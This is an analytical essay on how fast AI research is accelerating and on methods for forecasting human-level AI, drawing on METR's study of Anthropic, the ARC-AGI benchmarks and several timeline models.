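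METR's conclusion is more remarkable than "twice as fast" makes it sound. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. If index scores follow the logarithm of effective compute, doubling their growth would require effective compute to grow 225-fold a year. If training compute still grew fivefold, better algorithms and data would have to provide a 45-fold gain instead of a threefold one. METR expected this kind of difficulty. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reprints part of METR's text in German, includes a warning that a large acceleration would be surprising, because progress depends on growth in compute and other inputs have diminishing returns.

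Either Anthropic's methods have improved extraordinarily fast, or index scores no longer follow effective compute as they used to. Reinforcement learning could have changed that relationship if it takes less compute than pretraining to raise scores on gradable tasks.

### How reliable the doubling is

The public can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's roughly 100-page report. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it.

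Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks". Anthropic does not appear to have done so by 4 December.

The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers only tasks that are easy to verify. But METR also notes that the index has sometimes risen more slowly than models' effects on real work.

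Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow. If its normal rate was 25% higher than the one METR measured, the speed-up would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. The size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks it already has.

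METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also said the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

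### Employees' own estimates

Anthropic's employees believe AI helps them far more than the index suggests. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's most capable unreleased model said it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had estimated about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence because people answered them quickly and an individual's gain does not translate directly into faster progress for the company.

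Both figures could be right. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments, doing all the other work 12 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.85 times as fast. That is close to METR's estimate, but it only weakly supports the polls because the 50% share is made up.

People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, as METR's trial with experienced developers found. METR (2026) surveyed AI users, who estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. In May, METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, which had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options.

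Code output is easier to count. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that if each line is as useful as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher can produce, but others at METR disagree.

One way to model a researcher's output is to multiply coding by other work, each raised to the power of its share of the job. If coding is a third of the job, writing eight times as much code doubles output (8^(1/3) = 2). But if AI uses twice as many lines to do the same thing, the useful increase in code is fourfold, and output rises 1.6-fold. The doubling therefore depends on AI not writing longer code than people do for the same task, which nobody has shown.

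### Whether something else caused the acceleration

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that rising inputs explain much of the gain. Anthropic's revenue and spending have grown greatly, so it can afford more staff, more experiments and better data than it could two years ago. METR's finding rules out only one input, training compute.

If the index rises by a fixed amount each time inputs double, though, inputs that grow at a steady rate can't explain an acceleration. An input that has doubled every year since before October 2025 would raise scores at the same pace throughout. To explain the change, some input must have started growing faster and continued to do so. According to Rodriguez, METR considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough, and concluded that these might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted so long.

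That works better against the idea of a one-time boost than against Imas and Garicano's argument. Spending on data could have begun to grow faster in late 2025 and kept growing at the new rate, which would sustain the acceleration for as long as the money lasted. METR saw figures that could help settle this question, but outsiders can't see them because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate.

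The causes of the acceleration seem to have changed over time. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Claude Mythos Preview appeared in early 2026, and Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found that Anthropic seemed to have made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. Anthropic attributed the gains to human research, not to help from AI. That spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* likewise judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. METR's conclusion that AI now causes most of the acceleration is about October 2026, so it is compatible with Anthropic's and Todd's views of the spring.

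METR's researchers had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. These low expectations make it less likely that METR saw what it expected, but they don't make up for the missing evidence.

### OpenAI's index

OpenAI's figures suggest a slower pace. Its internal index has reportedly risen 16.4 points a year, which is close to the industry trend and about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI found for leading reasoning models. OpenAI's researchers also use AI agents heavily, so if agents had doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, we might expect a clearer effect at OpenAI.

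Several things could explain this. Anthropic may use its models more effectively, or OpenAI's research may depend more on large experiments. The two companies' indices may also contain different tasks. An annual average could also hide a recent acceleration. If OpenAI's index had risen at 14 points a year for six months and then at 18.8 for six more, the average would still be 16.4. But the second rate would be only 34% faster than the first, well short of METR's central estimate for Anthropic.

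OpenAI has suggested another way to track progress. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that the company published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity, or e^loss, measures how well a model predicts text, in this case before reinforcement learning. If companies published it for comparable text, outsiders could use it instead of scores for gradable tasks to see whether pretraining had sped up. But perplexity would not capture any gains from reinforcement learning, where AI may help most.

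### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Even if METR is right about Anthropic, progress may not keep getting faster. Tom Cunningham and colleagues modelled how AI might accelerate research and concluded that the feedback was not currently strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. METR's *Notes* introduced their work in July 2026. Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger.

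If Naam measures strength as r × s, his estimate implies a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2, and AI would eventually speed up progress by only 11% to 25%. METR's central estimates imply a much stronger loop. If AI is responsible for 80% of a doubling, it has raised the pace by a factor of up to 1.8, which implies a strength of about 0.44. The loop would have to become a little over twice as strong to run away. This calculation is rough because it treats the present pace as settled and uses the whole index as a measure of algorithmic progress.

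The two estimates may also describe different things. METR studied one leading company, whereas the strength of the loop across the industry depends on how quickly other companies adopt its methods. Cunningham and colleagues published their work before METR had seen Anthropic's data.

The strength of the loop will change as models improve. METR found that AI currently speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that models will soon contribute more on their own. Greater autonomy would raise s, but scarce chips would lower it, as would projects where experiments take up most of the remaining time.

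METR saw no evidence that a major obstacle in algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would stop progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident in that finding, because its view of the obstacles changed several times as it received more information. Progress could also continue without speeding up. Cotra describes superintelligence within a year as a naive extrapolation that holds only if the acceleration compounds.

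Anthropic has since said that it will slow the loop slightly. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes an essay of 30 November in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to in the near future. Anthropic will keep each new frontier model out of capabilities research for 14 days after it finishes training. Safety research is exempt, and the company decides which work counts as safety research. Anthropic trained three new internal models between July and October, so two weeks is a noticeable share of the time between models. But researchers can use the previous model while they wait, so they lose only the extra help the new one would have given.

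## Whether current methods lack something essential

A growth rate describes improvement only at what the tests cover. The Epoch Capabilities Index could rise 14 points a year for another decade while an ability that none of its benchmarks tests doesn't improve at all. If human-level AI requires such an ability and present methods can't produce it, growth rates can't predict when it will arrive, because that depends on when somebody finds a better method. Several prominent researchers think present methods do lack something essential, but they disagree about what is missing and so predict different failures.

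### Unfamiliar problems

Gary Marcus thinks current methods lack the ability to generalise reliably. In a talk at the Royal Society in October 2025, reported by the research trade magazine R&D World, he called language models "deeply flawed imitators" that often go wrong on problems unlike those in their training, a weakness he says he first wrote about in 1998. He prefers systems with specialised parts, such as AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structure of proteins. He also said that the gains from scaling were running out, and cited GPT-5 as a disappointment.

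The remark about scaling now looks wrong, since the index has risen from 150 to 174 since GPT-5. The separate claim about generalisation matters more. If Marcus is right, models should keep failing on unfamiliar problems however well they do on familiar ones. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, concedes that models are "very jagged", superhuman at many tasks and poor at some basic ones. But he expects even their weakest areas to become good enough for almost any intellectual task done on a computer. Ordinary benchmarks can't settle the disagreement, because outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on.

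### Chollet's test of novelty

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet designed a test of intelligence, which he defines as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. By this definition, a long list of existing skills proves little. Each puzzle in the test, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembered answers don't help.

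*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC tests, reports that scores stayed below 20% until 2024. That year Chollet called language models a dead end for AGI and said OpenAI had set the field back by five to ten years, according to Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. Scores then rose quickly once models began to reason before answering. Models without that step still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

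ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but combines several rules in one puzzle. ARC-AGI-3, released a year later, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games that have no instructions, so players have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal themselves. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them could finish. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can finish each game, not that a typical person can finish them all.

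The score for each level depends on the number of moves:

level score = (human moves / AI moves)²

The human figure is the median number of moves among people who finished the level. A model that needs twice as many moves scores 25% on that level. The testers stop a model at five times the human figure, so any level it finishes earns at least 4%. Later levels count for more. A total below 1% therefore means that a model rarely got past the opening levels.

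| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | Best AI model | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | by July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's context management | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |

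The 95% comes from OpenAI's own table of results. Many news reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two models ran under different set-ups. Under the same set-up, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for one generation of models.

### What the scores settle

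These results refute the claim that systems built on language models can't work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment. They also count against the weaker claim that such systems succeed only by trying everything. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people even when it won. With OpenAI's context management, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

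Failures that look built-in can also disappear quickly. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%. By September a successor to GPT-5.5 had scored 62.7%.

Some of the gain may come from practice, though. A company can have a model invent thousands of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct ones. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that this happened, by accident or design, with the first two tests. It cites as evidence that Gemini 3 used ARC's numbering of the colours in its reasoning without being told it. The jump from 3% to 95% on ARC-AGI-2 may therefore overstate how much better models have become at truly new problems.

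Practice helps less on ARC-AGI-3 because the private games share few mechanics with the 25 public ones. Practice could still teach a model how such games tend to work, and outsiders can't tell how much practice GPT-6 Astra had.

Much smaller teams have now solved ARC-AGI-2 as well. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (Fields Model Initiative, 2026), the winners' own press release, reports that their system scored 91.25% in the ARC Prize, whose results came out on 4 December. The previous year's winner scored 24%. The new system used open-source AI and had no internet access. However, competitors build their systems for these puzzles, so their scores are weaker evidence of general ability than a general-purpose model's.

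Compared with humans, GPT-6 Astra is also far less efficient in money than in moves. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus a bonus for each one they finished. Falling prices could close that gap within a couple of years. The test's narrowness is a more lasting limitation. Each game has fixed rules and a definite end. ARC Prize doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and notes that the real world is more complex and open-ended. Marcus's objection still applies to complex, open-ended work, but it has much less support than it had in March.

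### Learning that lasts

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AI agents lack continual learning, so people can't tell them something and expect them to remember it. Once training ends, using a model doesn't change it. Anything it works out during a job is kept only in the text it is currently processing and any notes its software saves. A new employee, by contrast, learns on the job, and may go from being of little use in the first week to being indispensable after a year.

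If this is the essential gap, AI should do well on hard tasks that come with everything needed to solve them, and badly in jobs that depend on months of accumulated experience. METR's tasks were mostly of the first kind, so growing time horizons don't address Karpathy's objection.

ARC-AGI-3 gives a partial answer, because the two set-ups differ mainly in memory. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's version also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories into summaries (compaction). GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with these aids at the lowest reasoning setting, compared with 62.7% without them at the highest. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. With the same two aids, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in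 which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

So part of what looked like an inability to learn came from software that threw away what the model had already worked out. This is good evidence that notes and summaries can replace lasting learning for the length of a game, but weak evidence that they can do so for a year-long job. If, for illustration, each summary kept 95% of what matters, only 36% would be left after 20 rounds. An agent could avoid this loss by storing its full notes and searching them, and a company could train its next model on records of the work. Either might be enough without any new method, but the ARC games are far too short to test this.

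### Work that software can't mark

Another version of the objection concerns training. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if the underlying model already knows the field well and gets exact feedback on whether its answers are correct. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions, but negotiation doesn't provide exact feedback, so this view predicts very fast progress in some fields and much slower progress in others.

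The record of 2026 fits that prediction fairly well. ERR Novaator's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, a commentary from Estonia's public broadcaster, describes two claimed solutions to famous open problems. In September, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Anthropic's AI to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of prime numbers. Several independent mathematicians and the Mathlib Initiative, which checks proofs, confirmed it. These results are astonishing, but they don't count against the objection, because a proof is the kind of work that others can check. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count against it either, because the game shows when a level is won. METR's finding that models still lack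 judgement also fits the prediction.

The argument's weak point is the word "exactly". Developers already train models on human preferences, which are inexact, and they can pay experts to write marking criteria or have another model do the grading. If a grader picks the better of two answers 70% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the majority verdict of 25 gradings is right about 98% of the time. But if graders share a bias, such as favouring confident prose, more grading only teaches the model to exploit it. Whether training can work for judgement therefore depends on how independent graders' mistakes are. *ARC-AGI-3* treats cost as part of the limit, and predicts that automation will spread first to fields where building the data and the checks is worth the money.

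### What researchers thought in early 2025

Doubts like these were once the majority view. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed researchers for its 2025 report *Future of AI Research*. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were from universities and 19% from companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

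The survey is now mainly of historical interest. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), the panel behind it worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Reasoning models were new then or didn't yet exist. Soon afterwards, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 3%, and no AI had come close to solving a problem like Navier–Stokes.

Whether these advances prove the 76% wrong depends on what each of them meant by "current approaches". Those who meant pretraining alone have a good case, since progress on Chollet's puzzles required reasoning, but the case is much weaker if it covers neural networks of every kind.

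Over 60% of the researchers thought that human-like reasoning would require a large share of symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules, but this answer is similarly ambiguous. GPT-6 Astra invented an algebraic shorthand to record the rules of ARC's games, and when it could run code, it wrote search programs and planners for them. It used symbols without OpenAI having to design a separate symbolic system.

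The history also shows that the objection can be right without implying that human-level AI is far off. Something was missing in early 2024, and companies found it within the year. We can't tell from that case whether the next gap will take one year or twenty to close.

### The physical world

Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the biggest thing missing from current methods is a model of the physical world. In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he argues that language has turned out to be easy for AI, while the physical world is hard. He says no robot can do what a ten-year-old can do without training, and no car can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in hours.

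He illustrates the gap with a calculation reported in *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức. A typical language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes of text, taken from a large part of the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in some two megabytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 100 terabytes from sight alone.

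The comparison shows that text isn't the only large source of data, but not that text provides too little. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so 100 terabytes of visual data may be largely redundant. Developers can also train models on video.

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun regards language models as a dead end and left Meta to build an alternative at his company AMI Labs. His "world models" learn to predict the consequences of actions. They predict a compressed description of what will happen and leave out unpredictable details, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree.

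GPT-6 Astra can already do something similar on a small scale. In one maze game, it wrote a program to track moving guards and another to compare its predictions with what happened. But the game used a 64-by-64 grid, and nothing moved between turns. A robot folding laundry handles cloth that falls differently each time, and things keep moving while it decides what to do. LeCun says that current systems excel at coding and mathematics, so his objection applies much less to definitions of human-level AI that cover only remote work.

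Robotics in 2026 is well behind software, though LeCun's example of cars is demanding. Driverless taxis such as Waymo's already carry passengers in several American cities, but only in areas their operators have prepared for. The internet has far less data on touch and movement than on text, so developers have to collect much of it themselves. If 10,000 robots each recorded ten movements a second around the clock, they would take over six years to record 20 trillion movements. A movement isn't equivalent to a token, though, and simulation can supply part of the data. Mistakes are also a problem, because one in a real kitchen or factory does far more damage than a failed run of a program.

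Adding physical work to the definition of human-level AI can only move the forecast date later or leave it unchanged. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance that AI will match people at all remote work by 2040 and, if it does, a 40% chance that robots will also match them at physical work by then. The chance of meeting the wider definition by 2040 is 0.7 × 0.4, or 28%. The gap between the dates for the narrower and wider definitions could shrink if AI systems that do research also speed up robotics, but they would still have to wait for real machines to finish each trial.

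## Turning trends into a date for human-level AI

To get a date from a trend, a forecaster has to decide what level of the measured quantity would count as human-level AI. Forecasters have done this in several ways, and their dates range from next year to mid-century or later.

### Base rates

The simplest method ignores what AI can do and considers only how long people have been trying to build it. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, treated each year since the field began in 1956 as one attempt at AGI, meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and as cheaply. The chance of success is the same every year, but nobody knows what it is, so each failed year is evidence that it is low. The chance of success within the next n years is

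P = n / (1/p − 1 + m + n)

Here p is the chance we would have given the first year and m is the number of years without success. Suppose p was 1 in 300. After 70 failures, the chance for the next year is 1 in 370, and if that year fails too, the chance for the following year is 1 in 371. The chance of twenty more failures is 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 388/389. This cancels to 369/389, or about 95%, so the chance of success within twenty years is about 5%. It doesn't reach 50% for 369 years.

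The twenty-year chance depends heavily on the starting guess. It is 11% if p was 1 in 100 and 2% if p was 1 in 1,000.

Calendar years are a poor measure of effort because AI research uses far more people and chips now than it did in 1960. Davidson therefore also counted attempts in researcher-years and in compute. Suppose each doubling of training compute is one attempt, again with a first chance of 1 in 300. The perceptron, a neural network of the late 1950s, took roughly a million operations to train, and Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶, so compute has doubled about 70 times in 70 years. It now grows fivefold a year, which is 2.3 doublings. Twenty years at that rate would add 46 attempts and raise the chance to 11%. But if compute grows fivefold a year for only four more years and then 1.5-fold a year, there will be about 19 attempts and the chance falls back to 5%.

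In 2021, Davidson's central estimate was about an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036, and other plausible choices gave estimates from 1% to 18%. A calculation that counts only calendar years, with p at 1 in 300, gives 4% by 2036.

The method's weakness is that it leaves out a lot of evidence. A year without AGI would lower the estimate even if a mathematician used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis that year. One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the method, called the method useless because a "first trial" has no clear meaning and so can't have a sensible probability.

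Another reader, commenting on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, thought the estimate should be higher. If the number of people interested in AI timelines grows exponentially until AI arrives, about half of all such people live during the last doubling, so anyone thinking about the question should expect AI soon. But people who reasoned this way during the AI boom of the 1980s would have been wrong. A base rate is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about current AI, but we know a good deal about it.

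### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, used the human brain to estimate how much compute is enough. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system, then looked for the year in which somebody could afford it:

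spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic gain ≥ compute needed

Cotra's estimates of the compute needed range from about 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ operations. The lowest is the number of operations a brain performs in a billion seconds, or about 32 years, if it performs about 10¹⁵ a second. The highest covers the brain activity of all our ancestors over the course of evolution. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, which were based on training a neural network about as powerful as a brain. Her median date was around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that a less capable system would be enough if it could speed up AI research.

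Her assumptions about algorithms now look too cautious. She expected better methods to halve the compute needed every two to three years, but algorithms have historically improved 3× a year, which halves the compute needed every seven or eight months. Suppose transformative AI needs 10³⁴ operations with 2020 methods, near the middle of her range, and training compute keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level in 2025. Developers would then reach the target in about four years if algorithms improve 3× a year, or about eight if the compute needed halves only every two and a half years.

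Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, objected in 2021 that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that how much one needs is little guide to how much the other needs. The lowest anchor supports his objection, because Grok 4's training used 500 times as much compute as 32 years of brain activity, and Grok 4 was not human-level. The highest anchor doesn't help set a date either, because reaching it from Grok 4 would take about twenty years of fivefold annual growth in training compute, which is impossible given the limits on money and energy. The date therefore depends on how much weight the forecaster gives each anchor in between, and there is little evidence to guide that choice.

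### Extrapolating the time horizon

METR's time horizon avoids comparisons with the brain, because it measures AI's work in human hours. The forecaster picks a starting horizon, a target and a doubling time, T:

wait = T × log₂(target / start)

A common target is a task length of 2,000 hours, or one working year. The table compares starting from the top of Todd's estimate for the best public models (40 hours at 50% success) with starting from Naam's figure for real tasks at OpenAI (16 minutes at 80% success). A doubling time of 3.6 months is close to the recent pace, and seven months is METR's original long-run estimate.

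| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 7 months each | Doubling time for a 20-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours, 50% success on tests | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months | 43 months |
| 16 minutes, 80% success on real tasks | 12.9 | 3.9 years | 7.5 years | 19 months |

METR has never measured a trend nearly as slow as one doubling every 43 months. A doubling every 19 months is more plausible. OpenAI's success rates, extrapolated down to short tasks, suggest that the 80% horizon on real work grew only from 13 minutes to 16 between March and October 2026. At that pace, the horizon would take 20 to 25 years to reach a working year, depending on how the figures are rounded. But a change of three percentage points in one of the success rates would cut that to about six years.

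The target is also a matter of judgement. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, Second Thoughts' response to METR's 2025 study, suggests that most jobs don't require much planning over more than a month. If a month is enough, the target is about 167 hours, which removes 3.6 doublings from either row and brings the date forward by 13 months at the faster rate and 25 at the slower one.

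An AI with a working-year horizon might still fall short of human level, because the horizon applies only to the kind of task that METR tests. Second Thoughts points out that the original study left out kinds of problem that language models struggled with. METR rated its tasks for messiness on a scale of 0 to 16. The longer ones averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR's newer tasks are more open-ended, but a horizon measured on them still applies only to similar tasks. Second Thoughts compares kinds of work to manufactured products, which all become cheaper with experience but at very different rates. Solar panels, for example, become cheaper much faster than wind turbines. Marcus's example is that a long horizon in software doesn't guarantee that an AI can watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly.

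The 50% horizon seems to vary widely even within software. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, it is about 20 times longer on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on typical work inside AI companies. If the horizon on METR's tasks is 40 hours, it would be about 800 hours on the easily checked tasks and 13 to 20 hours on the internal work. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach a working year in about five months on the easily checked tasks and about two years on the internal work. Redwood Research also thinks the gap on internal work is not growing quickly, a more optimistic reading than Naam's.

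### What a compute slowdown would do

A horizon trend can continue only as long as whatever drives it does. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assumed that the driver is compute. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025, and from this they derive a simple rule:

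future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

Growth here means growth of the logarithm, so if compute starts to take twice as long to double, the horizon does too.

They checked one part of this by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share the same algorithms. On logarithmic axes, horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line, and a single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the families. The line flattened a little at the top, perhaps because the largest models had too little training data for their size. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%.

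The forecast used OpenAI's spending plans, which implied that compute growth would slow from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The delay is longer for more distant milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. It is also longer if the flattening at the top is real, in which case the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% success rises from two years to seven.

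Since then, horizons have begun doubling in about four months instead of seven, but growth in training compute has not sped up to match, which contradicts one of the model's premises. The model also rules out a feedback loop in which AI does more of the research, because it assumes that only compute limits algorithmic progress. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by 45%, but the link between compute and horizons could weaken much more if AI replaces researchers.

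We can still use their rule to see how much a slowdown could matter. In the next table, we assume that compute grows fivefold a year for two years and 1.5-fold a year after that, so each doubling of the horizon then takes about four times as long.

| Starting horizon and doubling time | Wait for a working year, no slowdown | Wait with a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours, 3.6 months | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |
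| 40 hours, 7 months | 3.3 years | 7 years |
| 16 minutes, 3.6 months | 3.9 years | 9 years |
| 16 minutes, 7 months | 7.5 years | 24 years |

The drop is sharper than a real one would be, since the existing stock of chips would keep growing for a while. But a gentler slowdown would produce the same pattern. AI reaches human level before compute growth slows under the optimistic assumptions, while most of the progress needed still remains at that point under the pessimistic ones.

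### The AI Futures forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses a simulation of AI research that includes the feedback loop Whitfill and colleagues leave out. In the simulation, AI takes over more of the research as it improves. The group's forecasts changed a lot during 2026.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
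| January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Before the November update | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would give up its human programmers to keep. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attribute the April change partly to METR's data, which led them to shorten their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo, who runs the group, also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, this cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

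In August the group switched its preferred guide from the horizon to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. A simplified version of the new method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August, the doubling time at five months and the uplift needed at 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

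Nobody has measured today's uplift well. Anthropic's employees estimate theirs at about 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR trial suggested a figure as low as 1.04, though METR thought that was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The same calculation gives the spring of 2030 if it starts from 1.04.

Kokotajlo took some confidence from getting nearly the same date from horizons, uplift and company revenue. But he had chosen the inputs for all three by judgement, and the group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously favoured its existing views. His colleagues allowed more for mistakes in the model. Lifland set his dates later than the model's, and Brendan Halstead lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%.

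Press reports have confused the order of these changes. In January, HotNews.ro, citing the Guardian, reported that the group now expected superintelligence in 2034 (*Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, 2026). On 12 October, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) repeated the date in its headline, although its text dates the change to January. By October, Kokotajlo had already moved his forecasts earlier twice.

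### How much rests on one study

The November forecast followed METR's study of Anthropic, which put the company's pace at about twice its earlier rate and credited AI with roughly 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had given that less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They then forecast the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

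| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Their model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending employees' estimates of their own productivity | mid-2028 |

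The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. All of these forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

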